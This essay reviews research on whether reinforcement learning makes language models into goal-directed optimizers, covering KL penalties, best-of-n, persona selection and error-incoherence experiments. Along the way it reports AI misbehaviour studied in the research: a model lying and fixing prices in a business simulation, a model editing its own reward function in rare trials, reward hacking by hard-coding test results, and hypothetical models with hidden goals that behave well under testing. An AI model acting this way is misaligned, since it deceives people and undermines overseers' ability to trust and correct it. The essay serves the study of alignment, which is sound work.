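Developers can also raise the reward without training anything. They draw n texts from the base model, score them all and keep the best, a method called best-of-n. Its distance from the base model is easy to work out if no two texts have the same score. Rank all texts from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), so that a single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale. The best of n draws lands at rank u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of that density gives

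ln n − (n − 1)/n nats.

Researchers long treated this formula as the exact distance. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound, although a close one when the model is unlikely to draw the same text twice. In their simplest counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. The formula grows without limit as n increases, but the true distance never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because selection can at most remove the bad output.

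For n = 1,000 the bound is 5.9 nats, and for n = 1,000,000 it is 12.8. The base model wrote every text that best-of-n returns, so best-of-n is a clear case of a conditioned predictor. Beirami and colleagues also cite experiments in which best-of-n gained more than RL with a KL penalty did for a given distance from the base model. If plain selection does about as well as RL, there is less reason to think that RL must have built something new to earn its rewards.

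But a policy this close to the base model can still behave very differently from it. A policy within 5.9 nats of the base model can do something every time if the base model does it at least once in about 370 attempts. It can do something half the time even if the base model does it only about once in half a million. So if a strong base model portrays a competent and unscrupulous schemer in one continuation out of a thousand, a policy that always portrays the schemer may be only 6.9 nats away. Jozdien's optimizer, in the behavioural sense, could then be close to the base model because it is a conditioned predictor.

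The distance also depends on what counts as one sample. Picking the best of 1,000 complete answers gives a bound of 5.9 nats for the whole answer, but picking the best of 1,000 options at each of a hundred steps makes the bound a hundred times as large. If the scorer judged the options at each step by what they lead to, the whole system would be a planning program.

### Reading the formula backwards

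The KL penalty can be split into two parts. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the identity

−D(π‖π₀) = H(π) + E[ln π₀(x)],

where H(π) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how varied its output is. RL with a KL penalty is thus ordinary RL with a bonus for variety and an additional reward for writing what the base model would have written.

Any language model π is the best policy for some reward. If the reward of a text x is β ln π(x) and the entropy bonus has weight β, the objective for a policy π′ is −β D(π′‖π), which is zero when π′ = π and negative otherwise. In the example with β = 1, the form letter gets a reward of −0.11, the apology −2.41 and the refund −4.61, and the best policy writes them 90, 9 and 1 per cent of the time. Even before reinforcement learning, the base model is therefore a perfect optimizer for a reward that nobody chose, and so is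 a network with random weights.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, proved a version of this for single tokens. They treat the text so far as a state and the next token as an action. A Q-function gives the total future reward expected from taking an action in a state, and a soft Q-function also counts the entropy bonus. They conclude that the scores a language model computes for possible next tokens are always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward, though the reward may be irregular. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, uses this relationship. It treats β ln [π(x)/π₀(x)] as the reward, so it has the same optimum as RL with a KL penalty but doesn't require running RL.

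Every language model is an optimizer in the formal sense, so that sense cannot settle the dispute. A purely formal sense of "conditioned predictor" cannot settle it either, because any policy π is the base model π₀ updated on a reward of β ln [π(x)/π₀(x)], provided π₀ assigns nonzero probability to everything π does. Even the policy that always seizes the steel mills is the base model conditioned on somebody seizing them.

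Korbak and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from the mathematics. They argued that RL without a KL penalty makes language models degenerate, while methods that match a target distribution without RL work well, so RL with a KL penalty must succeed because it also matches a target distribution. In their view, calling the process RL only redescribes it. This is a fair point about why the training works, but it doesn't establish what the trained network will do in situations that training did not cover, where the two descriptions can lead to different predictions. The model is usefully described as a conditioned predictor if one short condition, such as "a helpful expert wrote this", predicts its behaviour in new situations. If one short objective predicts that behaviour better, especially where no plausible writer would act that way, "optimizer" is the better word.

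### The conditioning hypothesis

*Conditioning Predictive Models* turns this into a hypothesis about real systems. Its RLHF conditioning hypothesis is that a model trained with RL from human feedback (RLHF) is well described as a predictive model that implements some condition on its pretraining distribution, rather than as some sort of agent. The paper calls this "plausible, but uncertain". The plan to use predictors safely depends heavily on it. If the hypothesis is true, developers can choose a reward to get a condition they consider safe. But if RL has produced an agent with its own objective, the agent will keep pursuing that objective whatever condition they choose.

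The hypothesis could fail in two ways. The first depends on the order in which the model learns things. Suppose RL begins with a model that predicts how a very helpful person would reply. A full prediction of that person includes much that earns no reward, such as their moods and writing mistakes. Training may remove all of this and leave only the machinery for getting results, which would then choose the model's outputs directly. This is close to the previous section's argument for an optimizer. The proposed remedy is to preserve the model's general ability to predict by mixing pretraining text into the RL or using a KL penalty.

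The other way depends on how simple the final model is. A prompt supplies the condition from outside the model, but after RL the weights have to contain it. A condition such as "everything that this company's raters would approve of" may take a long description. An agent with a simple goal and a good understanding of its situation could work out what the raters want whenever it needed to, so if training favours simple solutions, it may favour the agent. *Conditioning Predictive Models* considers the hypothesis much less safe in this case, because starting from a real predictor gives little protection if training produces the same result from any starting point.

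It is also hard to know which condition RL has imposed. A reward for helpfulness fits "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" equally well. So the trained model could be dangerous even if it remains a conditioned predictor.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* offers no single test that would refute the hypothesis and stresses how hard it is to tell a conditioned predictor from an agent. But it does treat mode collapse, which is common under RL, as evidence against the hypothesis. A model with mode collapse settles on one successful kind of answer and neglects others that are just as good. For example, a model trained to avoid harm may refuse innocuous requests. The optimal policy π* would not do this, and if real models depart from π* in one systematic way, they may also depart from it in ways that matter more. The reasoning also suggests testing whether the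 model's behaviour changes with the condition, by placing it in a document where a helpful assistant has no part.

### The assistant as a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, defend a looser version of the view in *The Persona Selection Model*. They build on the idea of a simulator and its simulacra and add evidence from trained models. They propose that later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, and that the user of a chatbot is dealing mostly with that character.

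When Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, it also began to express a wish to harm people, which nobody had rewarded. Marks and colleagues explain that a person who slips security holes into a customer's program is more likely to be malicious than a randomly chosen programmer, so the training is evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. In support of this explanation, the general malice does not appear when the user in the training examples openly asks for insecure code, even though the model learns to write nearly the same code. A conditioned predictor should behave this way, because insecure code is not evidence of malice when the user asked for it. However, the experiment used written examples rather than RL, so it shows that further training can work like conditioning, but not that RL does.

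Studies of the networks' internals also support this view. Wang and colleagues found a feature inside GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, that strongly controls this kind of malice and is also active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Lu and colleagues found a direction inside several models that separates the Assistant from other characters, and the base models already had this direction. Marks and colleagues warn that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

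Behaviour very unlike that of any person, fictional character or machine in the training data would count against the persona selection model, but not every strange mistake would. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the novelist may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known better, but is still writing a character either way. The novelist would be doing something else if the digits in the dialogue were a coded message to the reader. Language models that miscount the letters in a word are, on this account, like the ignorant novelist. The exemption is reasonable, but it makes the model hard to refute, since almost any odd behaviour can be blamed on a clumsy portrayal, so the best evidence against it would be odd behaviour that reliably achieves something.

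Marks and colleagues also consider a strict version, in which later training amounts to conditioning in the sense of probability theory, and judge it somewhat too strong. One reason is an experiment in which a user tells the Assistant to work out a probability with dice if a coin lands heads, and to plan the poisoning of a city's water supply if it lands tails. The text stops just before the user reports the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over 50 variants, it strongly favoured whichever side led to the task it preferred, whereas its base model typically gave each side about half. A predictor of coin tosses has no reason to do that. Because the model was writing the user's words and not the Assistant's, the result suggests that the Assistant's preferences had biased the model's predictions about the world.

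This may be a small piece of optimization outside the character. Marks and colleagues offer another reading, in which the Assistant's traits have spread into everything the model writes. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two. The strict conditioning view has trouble explaining the result on either reading, because learning what the Assistant is like should not change the odds of a coin. Marks and colleagues also cite studies that found features specific to models after further training. In one study these made up less than 1 per cent of all features, which is consistent with most of the network being inherited, but the count alone is weak evidence of how much the new features affect the model's behavior.

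Marks and colleagues describe an intermediate possibility that they call a router. Suppose developers reward a chatbot for keeping users engaged. The model might learn to detect when a user is losing interest and switch to a different character. None of the characters wants to keep the user engaged, and at any moment the output looks like a predictor's, yet the system as a whole steers towards engagement. It would be an optimizer in the behavioural sense, though built almost entirely from predictor parts. Marks and colleagues expect such a router to be crude, with a goal that developers could guess from the training.

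Even if the persona selection model is entirely correct, the trained model could still behave as an optimizer, because the character it plays may be one. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, told to maximize a business's profits, fixed prices with its competitors and lied in negotiations, as a ruthless businessman, a familiar character, might do. Their view implies that people should look for the objective in the character, and it gives some hope that the objective will be recognizable. They expect that much more post-training would allow agency that belongs to no character. They also report that post-training grew substantially during 2025 without their noticing that the persona selection model had become a worse guide, though this is an impression from inside one company rather than a measurement.

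### What training reaches

The most serious objection to the mathematical argument is that π* is the best policy among all possible distributions, and a training run may end somewhere else. Dymetman gives an example small enough to compute exactly. Each text is three tokens long, and each token is 0, 1 or 2, so there are 27 texts. A text passes if its first and last tokens match. Nine texts pass, and the base model produces one of them about 35 per cent of the time. The policy being trained chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it cannot represent the filtered model, whose last token must match its first.

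At β = 0.2, the best policy Dymetman found put 97 per cent of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, the texts that need no memory beyond the previous token. It gave almost no probability to the six other passing texts, which hold about half of the filtered model's probability. At β = 0.1, it put 97 per cent on 000 alone. Other policies with the same limited memory were much closer to the filtered model, but they passed less often, and when β is small, a gain in the pass rate outweighs any loss of variety. The collapse also occurred when Dymetman let the policy look far enough back to represent the filtered model exactly, because training from the base model did not reach the optimum when the penalty was weak.

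A large language model has far more memory than this, but Dymetman notes that no model writing one token at a time can exactly match certain simple conditions. Memorizing one correct answer is always easier than reproducing all of them in the right proportions.

The direction of the divergence adds to the problem. Pretraining minimizes D(data‖model), which grows large if the model gives almost no probability to something people do write. RL with a KL penalty minimizes D(model‖π*), where the model comes first and the target second. *ARMOR* (2026) explains that this penalty discourages text that is unlikely under the base model but hardly discourages dropping good text altogether. A policy can therefore settle on a few shortcuts with little penalty, as long as the base model sometimes took them.

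*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* seems to contradict this, because it offers a proof that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof correctly shows that the best policy gives some probability to every output the base model could produce, but this is a weak guarantee. In the lost parcel example, the policy at β = 0.25 still writes the form letter about once in 1,800 replies, and most people would call that a collapse.

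One reply is to change the training. Dymetman favours methods that minimize the divergence in the pretraining direction, with the filtered model as the target, so that the policy gains by covering all the passing texts. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) argues, however, that divergence penalties in either direction fail to stop a policy from settling on a few strategies, and that the pretraining direction breaks down when rewards are very large.

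Another reply seems more important for the question of optimizers. Collapse shows that training misses π*, but it doesn't by itself show that training produces an agent. A policy that always writes 000 doesn't search for anything, just like the network that always prints x*. *Conditioning Predictive Models* even counts collapse as a possible advantage, since a predictor that spreads its probability widely will sometimes say things no human would.

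One finding also suggests that training stays near the formula for a while. Bai and colleagues found that, during RL from human feedback, the average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Korbak and colleagues list this finding as unexplained. The formula gives this relationship if rewards follow a bell curve under the base model. If the standard deviation is σ, the best policy for a given β gains σ²/β in average reward and has a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²) nats from the base model, so the gain is σ times the square root of twice the divergence. A model that moved through the best policies for smaller and smaller β would produce the curve that Bai and colleagues saw. Other training paths might produce a similar curve, so this is only weak support.

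### When the penalty is weak or missing

The result of Korbak and colleagues depends on the KL penalty, but Dymetman notes that some recent work on RL with automatic checks drops it, on the ground that it restricts long chains of reasoning. *PrAg-PO* (2026) shows why developers may want to drop the penalty. At β = 0.04, once the default in a popular software library, the penalty delayed collapse in training on mathematics, but accuracy was substantially lower than with the paper's own method, which varies the prompts instead.

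The size of β limits how far RL can amplify anything. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the best policy can multiply the probability of a text by at most exp(1/β). That factor is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 72 billion at β = 0.04, and at β = 0.001 there is effectively no limit. These figures are rough, because real recipes rescale rewards and apply the penalty token by token. But they suggest that even a penalty that developers find too strict would permit an enormous change in behaviour.

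*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that without a KL penalty, a pass-or-fail reward makes any distribution over correct answers equally good, including one that always gives the same answer. The filtered model is still among the best policies, but the reward doesn't favor it over the others. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse onto a few answers to the objective itself, which the KL penalty only counteracts. The collapse compounds because an answer that the model tries more often also gets reinforced more often.

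Defenders of the predictor view can answer that training often includes the penalty in another form. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that PPO, the most common RL algorithm at the time, limits how far each update moves the policy from the previous one, and that stopping training early has a similar effect. It cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which an explicit penalty did not increase true reward at a given distance from the starting model.

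In an ideal case this answer is exactly right. Suppose each round of training finds the best policy with a penalty of β = 1 for moving away from the last round's policy, and the base model plays no further part. Each round multiplies the probability of every text by exp(r(x)) and rescales. After four rounds the factor is exp(4r(x)), the same as for a single round at β = 0.25, and the company's reply to its customer would again offer a refund 99.6 per cent of the time. So a limit on each step keeps the policy within the family of tilted base models, but the tilt becomes steeper with every round. Without a penalty for moving away from the base model, longer training has the same effect as a lower β, and the prediction that RL only reweights becomes weaker as developers use more RL.

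### When the model has to act

Korbak and colleagues regard collapse onto a single text as a defect even if the reward is perfect and that text is the best one. Critics deny that a good decision-maker should be random. A doctor who has compared two treatments should prescribe the better one every time, and a policy with zero entropy is then the right result. If variety is useful, as when a user wants ten different ideas, developers can reward it directly, and there is no particular reason to expect internet text to contain the right amount.

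Korbak and colleagues partly anticipated this. They grant that people may care only about the single best output in translation or summarization, but note that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that the most probable output is often a poor one. Sampling several answers to a question and taking the most common one can work better. These are good reasons to keep a distribution somewhere in the system, but they don't require the final choice to be random.

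This objection rests on a disagreement about how well the reward measures what people want. If it measures that exactly, staying close to the base model gives up some of what people want for no benefit. But staying close protects against a reward that is only a rough proxy, because the worst ways of exploiting a proxy tend to be things people seldom write. The objection is therefore less about what RL produces than about what developers will ask of it. Developers who want a decision-maker and trust their reward will choose a small β, and under the formula the trained model will then be close to a maximizer.

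RL also stops being equivalent to conditioning on success when the model acts. Korbak and colleagues assume that the reward depends only on the text, but the reward of an agent that uses tools or deals with people also depends on luck, as in the previous section's game of resting, playing safe or gambling. There, weighting the recorded games by the exponential of their scores led the player to gamble 64 per cent of the time. RL with a KL penalty of β = 1, starting from the same habits, weights each move by the exponential of its average score. The resulting policy plays safe 96 per cent of the time, gambles about once in 500 games, and earns 5.9 points on average, compared with 2.8 for the other player.

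That policy is still a reweighting of the original player's habits, so a defender of the predictor view can still call it a conditioned predictor. But it no longer matches what a predictor would predict for a game that went well. The weight on each move now depends on what that move leads to on average, and the trained network has to supply that information, either through habits learned move by move or by forecasting outcomes during play.

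## The case that optimizers are hard to reach by training

A player who relies on habit can earn the same score as one who forecasts the outcome of each move, if both know the game well. People who think optimizers are hard to reach expect training to produce mostly habits. They doubt that a large collection of habits would make a model steadily pursue one objective, however capable it becomes.

Hägele and colleagues give the most general argument for this view. They describe a language model as a dynamical system, which is a state and a rule that determines the next state. The state is roughly the text so far, and each new token changes it. Most such rules don't move the system towards any particular outcome. To optimize a fixed loss, a rule has to move the system towards a low loss from any starting state. Such rules have measure zero among all possible rules, which means that a rule picked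 at random has no chance of being one of them, just as a point picked at random on a sheet of paper has no chance of landing on a given line.

A system whose state is a single number x shows where this comes from. Suppose the rule is

next x = a·x + c.

If a lies between −1 and 1, x settles at c/(1 − a). The loss x² is lowest at zero, and x settles there only if c is exactly zero. On a graph with a on one axis and c on the other, these perfect optimizers form a line, which has no area and so has measure zero. But x rarely needs to be exactly zero. If anything within 0.1 of zero is good enough, then with a = 0.5 any c between −0.05 and 0.05 will do, and the good optimizers cover a region of the graph with positive area.

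In the blog post accompanying the paper, Hägele and colleagues add that the number of constraints an optimizer must satisfy often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If we divide each dimension into ten intervals, an optimizer has to move in the right direction in ten cells for one dimension, a hundred for two, and 10¹⁰⁰ for a hundred. Training could not get that many cells right separately, but a network that has learned to move a little closer to a known target gets them all right at once, in any number of dimensions. The argument is stronger for tasks where no short rule works, which probably include running a company and curing a disease.

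Critics of the paper replied that nearly every interesting property has measure zero. Systems that can write grammatical English or do arithmetic have measure zero among all systems, yet developers have trained networks to do both. Training doesn't pick networks at random, so a property's rarity is weak evidence of how hard it is to reach by training. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, agreed and said his point was that developers have to work for almost everything they want from a model, including steady optimization.

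That conclusion counts against the idea that just making a predictor larger would produce an optimizer. It hardly affects Jozdien's claim, because RL is the kind of work Sohl-Dickstein has in mind, and developers do a lot of it because they want models that can finish long tasks. Evidence that steadiness lags far behind other abilities during training would be a more serious problem for Jozdien's claim.

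### Consistent and scattered failures

Hägele and colleagues looked for such evidence in the way models fail. A model that steadily pursues the wrong objective should fail in the same way every time, while a model without a steady objective should fail differently from one attempt to the next. To separate the two, they used a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance is how much individual attempts differ from that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error, and it ranges from 0, when all errors are consistent, to 1, when none are.

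Suppose two models each try many times to repair a program, and five tests check every attempt. A passed test counts as 1 and a failed test as 0. Model A always passes the same four tests and always fails the fifth. Model B passes each test in a random 80 per cent of its attempts. Both have an error of 0.2. Model A's squared bias is 0.2 and its variance is zero, so its error-incoherence is 0. Model B averages 0.8 on every test, so its squared bias is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Its error-incoherence is therefore 0.16/0.2 = 0.8.

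Model B's error-incoherence equals its pass rate because, for a single test with pass rate p, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the ratio of variance to error is always p. A model that improves from passing a test 20 per cent of the time to 80 per cent therefore becomes four times as incoherent by this measure.

The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models of different sizes. All of them reason in writing before answering and were among the leading models in summer 2025. Hägele and colleagues tested them on graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about topics such as being shut down or modified. Each model attempted each item at least 30 times. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of the formula based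 on KL divergence, and two other versions gave similar results.

In all these settings, errors were less consistent on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Some critics thought this trivial because models make more mistakes on harder questions, but harder questions could also make mistakes more consistent, for example by misleading a model the same way every time. Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question, so that difficulty couldn't explain any difference. They split the attempts at each question at the median length and found much higher error-incoherence in the longer half, although accuracy was nearly the same.

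Length may still be a symptom of incoherence rather than a cause. An attempt that goes wrong early might both run long and end in an unpredictable result. When Hägele and colleagues raised the models' reasoning budgets, allowing more thinking on every question, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced it much more. With o4-mini on GPQA, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while the bias stayed the same. If model B's results could be averaged in groups of four, its variance would fall from 0.16 to 0.04 and its error-incoherence from 0.8 to 0.5. But averaging can't help an agent that has already done something irreversible, such as deleting a database.

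The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy MMLU questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, while Meta's Llama 3 models were an exception on the hardest MMLU questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

The most useful test of Jozdien's claim would compare the same model before and after RL. Hägele and colleagues compared the accuracy of the base, instruction-trained and reasoning versions of Qwen3, but not their error-incoherence. Their main results therefore show how models fail after RL, but not whether RL made those failures more or less consistent.

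### Learning to imitate an optimizer

In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues tested more directly whether a model learns the right objective before it learns to pursue it reliably. They wrote a very simple optimizer and trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to imitate it.

The optimizer's task was to find the lowest point of a function of four variables,

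f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b),

which is lowest at x = b. The matrix A determines how sharply the function curves in each direction. Its condition number, the ratio of the sharpest curvature to the gentlest, was 50, so the function resembles a long, narrow valley. From most points on the side of such a valley, the steepest way down leads to the valley floor and only slightly towards b.

The optimizer used steepest descent, always moving a distance of 0.005 in the steepest downhill direction. Hägele and colleagues recorded 20,000 descents of 4,096 steps each from random starting points. They wrote each position and the step that followed it as a string of digits. Then they used ordinary next-token prediction to train transformers with 47,000 to 5 million weights to predict the digits of the step from the digits of the position.

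In the test, each transformer predicted a step, a program added that step to the position, and the transformer predicted the next step from there, for 2,048 steps in all. Every position in training had come from a correct path, but in the test each mistake moved the position slightly off the path, where the next prediction could be worse. Hägele and colleagues ran the test from 4,096 starting points and compared the final positions with b.

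The transformers always picked the most likely token, so the variation in final positions came from the different starting points, not chance. The test therefore closely matches Flint's behavioural definition, which involves many starting points and a small target. High bias means the final positions cluster around the wrong place, and high variance means they are spread out.

Larger transformers had less bias and less variance, but the bias fell faster, so variance made up a growing share of the error. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the models learn the correct objective faster than they learn to pursue it over a long sequence of steps. The growing share of variance doesn't make the larger models worse optimizers. If the squared bias fell from 1 to 0.01 and the variance from 1 to 0.1, error-incoherence would rise from 50 to 91 per cent, but the larger model would end up much closer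 to b from most starting points.

The transformers learned by imitation, so the experiment is weak evidence about what RL would do. Nothing in their training depended on where a descent ended. In RL, a model is rewarded for recovering from its own mistakes, so RL should reduce the drift that imitation left in place. The right objective was also unusually easy to learn. Every example came from the same function with the same lowest point, so there was no rival objective like the red objects in the maze. Critics added that the smaller transformers missed b because they lacked the ability to reach it, not because they had learned a different objective.

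The experiment can show how far prediction alone gets when the data come from an optimizer. The drift suggests that a base model might go off course during a long project even if it understands the aim. But the larger transformers followed the correct path for longer, and in one example that Hägele and colleagues plotted, the largest followed it almost perfectly. This gives some support to the view that RL would yield an optimizer, because if prediction already supplies the direction and most of the steps, RL only has to correct the drift.

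### What scattered failures can tell us

Hägele and colleagues see their results as evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

The main objection was that error-incoherence describes only a model's errors, however few there are. One critic imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which is almost completely incoherent by this measure but almost never fails. A broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything is perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein accepted the example of the broken model, but said the first model would still be better to have than one with a large bias, because when it went wrong it would not keep pursuing the same wrong goal.

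The team also accepted that "coherence" had been a confusing name, since it suggests things they had not measured, such as whether a model's errors are consistent within one attempt. Sohl-Dickstein said they had put the blog post together too hastily. The revised version makes clear that the measure concerns the make-up of a model's errors, not how many it makes or how consistent it is when it succeeds.

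A defender of the paper offered a better reason to care about the measure. Many people worry that a model will become very good at achieving things in general before its goal is right. Such a model should take the best route to its wrong goal every time, so its failures should be consistent. If failures become more scattered as models improve, that is evidence against this worry, but it is weak because the errors in these experiments were mostly wrong exam answers and failed repairs. A model that consistently gives the wrong answer in chemistry probably has a misconception rather than a hidden goal. A model with a hidden goal might also behave well during tests, so that its only visible errors were honest mistakes, which could well be scattered. Sohl-Dickstein answered that a deceptive model would show up as bias, but that is true only when the model acts on its goal.

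Sohl-Dickstein's view on whether RL produces optimizers is closer to Jozdien's than the paper's reputation suggests. He expects smarter models to act more like optimizers of the outcomes they were trained to achieve, and disputes only what the remaining failures will look like. The paper also divides bias into two parts, how far the model departs from the training objective and how far that objective departs from what people wanted. Hägele and colleagues worry that with a badly chosen objective, the second part would dominate as models improve. The result would be a capable model that consistently pursues a goal its developers rewarded by mistake.

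### Reward as a cause

An optimizer produced by RL need not have reward as its goal. Alex Turner, who works on AI alignment, argued this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), responding to people who seemed to think that RL agents must have reward as their goal because RL is about maximizing it. In a note added in 2023, he limited the essay to policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust a policy directly and do no planning.

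His argument starts from what reward does in such methods. In REINFORCE, the simplest of them, the weights change after the model writes a text x by

Δθ = η · r(x) · ∇ ln π_θ(x),

where η is a small constant and the last factor is the direction in which the weights must move to make x more likely. The reward r(x) sets the size of the step. It normally isn't an input to the network, and the update would be the same whether or not the network knew that rewards existed.

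Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. When the reward arrives, the network has been using something like a rubbish detector and a grasping routine, so the update strengthens those. The robot has never pressed the button itself, so no update has strengthened a tendency to press it. The robot may later work out that the button changes its weights, but that gives it no reason to want to press the button. If it has come to care about clearing rubbish, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to press buttons instead.

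Some RL methods have been mathematically proven to end up with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner replied that the proofs assume the learner keeps trying everything. A person who learned that way would end up crossing the world for cocaine if it were rewarding enough, but people can avoid this by deciding not to try it. He also rejected the argument that selecting agents for high reward must produce agents that want reward. Evolution selected for the spread of genes, yet humans mostly want other things. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that reliably goes with reward in training, as the colour red did in the maze.

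*Reward is not the optimization target* defines a "reward optimizer" behaviourally, as a system that reliably chooses reward without the finished task over the finished task without reward, whether or not it searches or represents reward internally. This is much narrower than the behavioural sense of "optimizer". Turner expected an intelligent version of his robot to steer towards a world without rubbish in a broad range of situations, which would make it an optimizer, although not of reward. So his argument is good evidence against the idea that RL automatically makes a model value its reward, but it doesn't show that optimizers are hard to reach.

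Turner's argument also assumed that an agent knows nothing about reward early in RL, and so has no thoughts about reward for RL to strengthen. But language models have read about reward before RL begins. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that he had overlooked this and that RL could strengthen such thoughts. He now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022, partly because a model may have read that clever AIs always seek reward, and may act accordingly. He still predicts that ordinary RL won't produce one by itself. In support, he cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead a Claude model gradually towards changing its own reward function. The model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

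Turner distinguishes a model that pursues reward itself from one that finds an unintended way to complete a task, such as writing the expected test results into a program. Most of what people call reward hacking is of the second kind. Some readers thought the distinction made little practical difference, since a model that will pass the test by any means is worrying even if reward is not its goal.

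### Search and habit

Beren Millidge, then at Conjecture, an AI safety company, gave the contrast between habits and forecasts a more exact form in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. A direct optimizer works out the best answer when a problem arises. In a situation s it computes

a = argmax E[R | s, a],

that is, the action a with the highest expected reward R. A chess program that searches through possible moves and replies does this approximately. An amortized optimizer has learned a function f from many earlier problems, and simply answers a = f(s).

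The term "amortized" comes from accounting, where a business spreads a large cost over many years. Suppose searching for an answer takes 1,000 units of computing every time, while training a network takes a million units and each of its answers takes 1. After about a thousand answers, the network has used less computing in total than searching would have. Nearly all of modern machine learning is amortized in this sense, including language models and the policy-gradient methods that Turner wrote about. Such a network generalizes from behaviour that earned reward in the past and doesn't calculate what would earn reward now.

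The two kinds of optimizer differ most when given more computing power. A direct optimizer searches further and may find a solution unlike any it has found before. An amortized optimizer gets closer to the distribution of solutions in its training data. Millidge imagines asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves AI alignment. No such book exists in the data, so a better predictor would only produce a better imitation of people today guessing what the book might contain. He therefore thinks amortized systems are probably safer and less likely to make sudden leaps in ability.

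This comparison assumes a fixed set of data. In RL, developers can use extra compute to let the model try more things, and its successes become new data. A commenter on Millidge's post pointed out that with unlimited experience, an amortized agent would also have data on every outcome its exploration reached. So the limit on amortized systems is much firmer for a base model than for one still being trained with RL.

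Many systems combine the two. In AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, learned networks suggested moves and evaluated positions, and a search algorithm used their outputs to look ahead. People seem to combine them too, acting from habit in familiar situations and planning when a problem is new and important. Millidge thought advanced AI would most likely be a mostly amortized hybrid.

In a later exchange with Turner, he agreed that policy-gradient methods don't make a model aim at reward, but objected that hybrids such as AlphaGo contain a part that aims at it. He expected AI to develop in that direction and thought most of the danger lay there. Turner replied that he would call such an agent reward-driven only if it worked well and most of its optimization came from the search. He noted that AlphaZero still played extremely well with its search turned off. He added that direct optimization had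 not worked at scale so far, and asked why that should change.

Turner's criterion is useful because researchers can measure it, by turning off a system's search and seeing how much worse it performs. This is simple when programmers wrote the search as a separate part, as they did in AlphaZero. It is much harder if the search developed inside a trained network, which is the case Jozdien feared. Millidge thought a network could develop search, because for some problems learning to search may be the best way to learn a mapping to good answers. But he thought this would be difficult in current networks. A language model computes each token in a fixed number of layers, with no loops, and search usually needs many repetitions.

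That obstacle applies only to search within the computation of a single token. Across tokens, the model can loop because it reads what it has already written. Millidge himself described written step-by-step reasoning as a very basic form of planning. Since then, developers have used RL to train models to reason at great length before they answer, including backtracking when an approach fails. So the architecture is now much less of an obstacle to direct optimization than when he wrote, as long as the search takes place in the text.

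### Whether habits can steer

If Turner and Millidge are right, RL on a language model produces only a bundle of learned habits. Whether those habits count as an optimizer in the behavioural sense depends on what the model does when it meets an obstacle.

Suppose a delivery robot moves on a ten-by-ten grid, and its destination is the north-east corner. Its program is a list of 99 habits, one for each of the other squares: go north in the last column, and go east everywhere else. The robot does no search, and nothing in the list specifies the destination. But it reaches the destination from every starting square, even if someone moves it to a different square along the way. Under Flint's definition, this is an optimizing system.

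If someone blocks a square, the robot will push against the obstacle forever, while a planner would go around it. Adding a habit of stepping north when something blocks the way east usually gets the robot past a single obstacle, but not out of a dead end. Each new habit lets the robot overcome a wider range of obstacles, which makes it more of an optimizer. But if the destination moves to the south-west corner, the robot needs a new habit for almost every square, while a planner only has to change one entry in its memory.

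Habits can also provide the steadiness that Hägele and colleagues found lacking. They note that variance builds up over a long sequence unless something corrects it. An agent that makes a fatal mistake in 1 per cent of its steps will complete a 100-step task only 37 per cent of the time. If it habitually checks its work and catches nine in ten of these mistakes, it will succeed 90 per cent of the time. It can do this checking without a search or an explicit goal. Outcome-based RL should strengthen the habit, because attempts that include it succeed more often.

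A language model's habits are also far more general than the robot's. If one supplier can't deliver, a model may try another, ask for an extension or look for a substitute, as people in its training data did. These habits are useful in almost any project, so together they might overcome obstacles that never came up in RL. They would also still work if the goal changed, unlike the robot's. The view that optimizers are hard to reach by training is therefore convincing only if "optimizer" means a system that searches internally or one that pursues a single objective in every situation.

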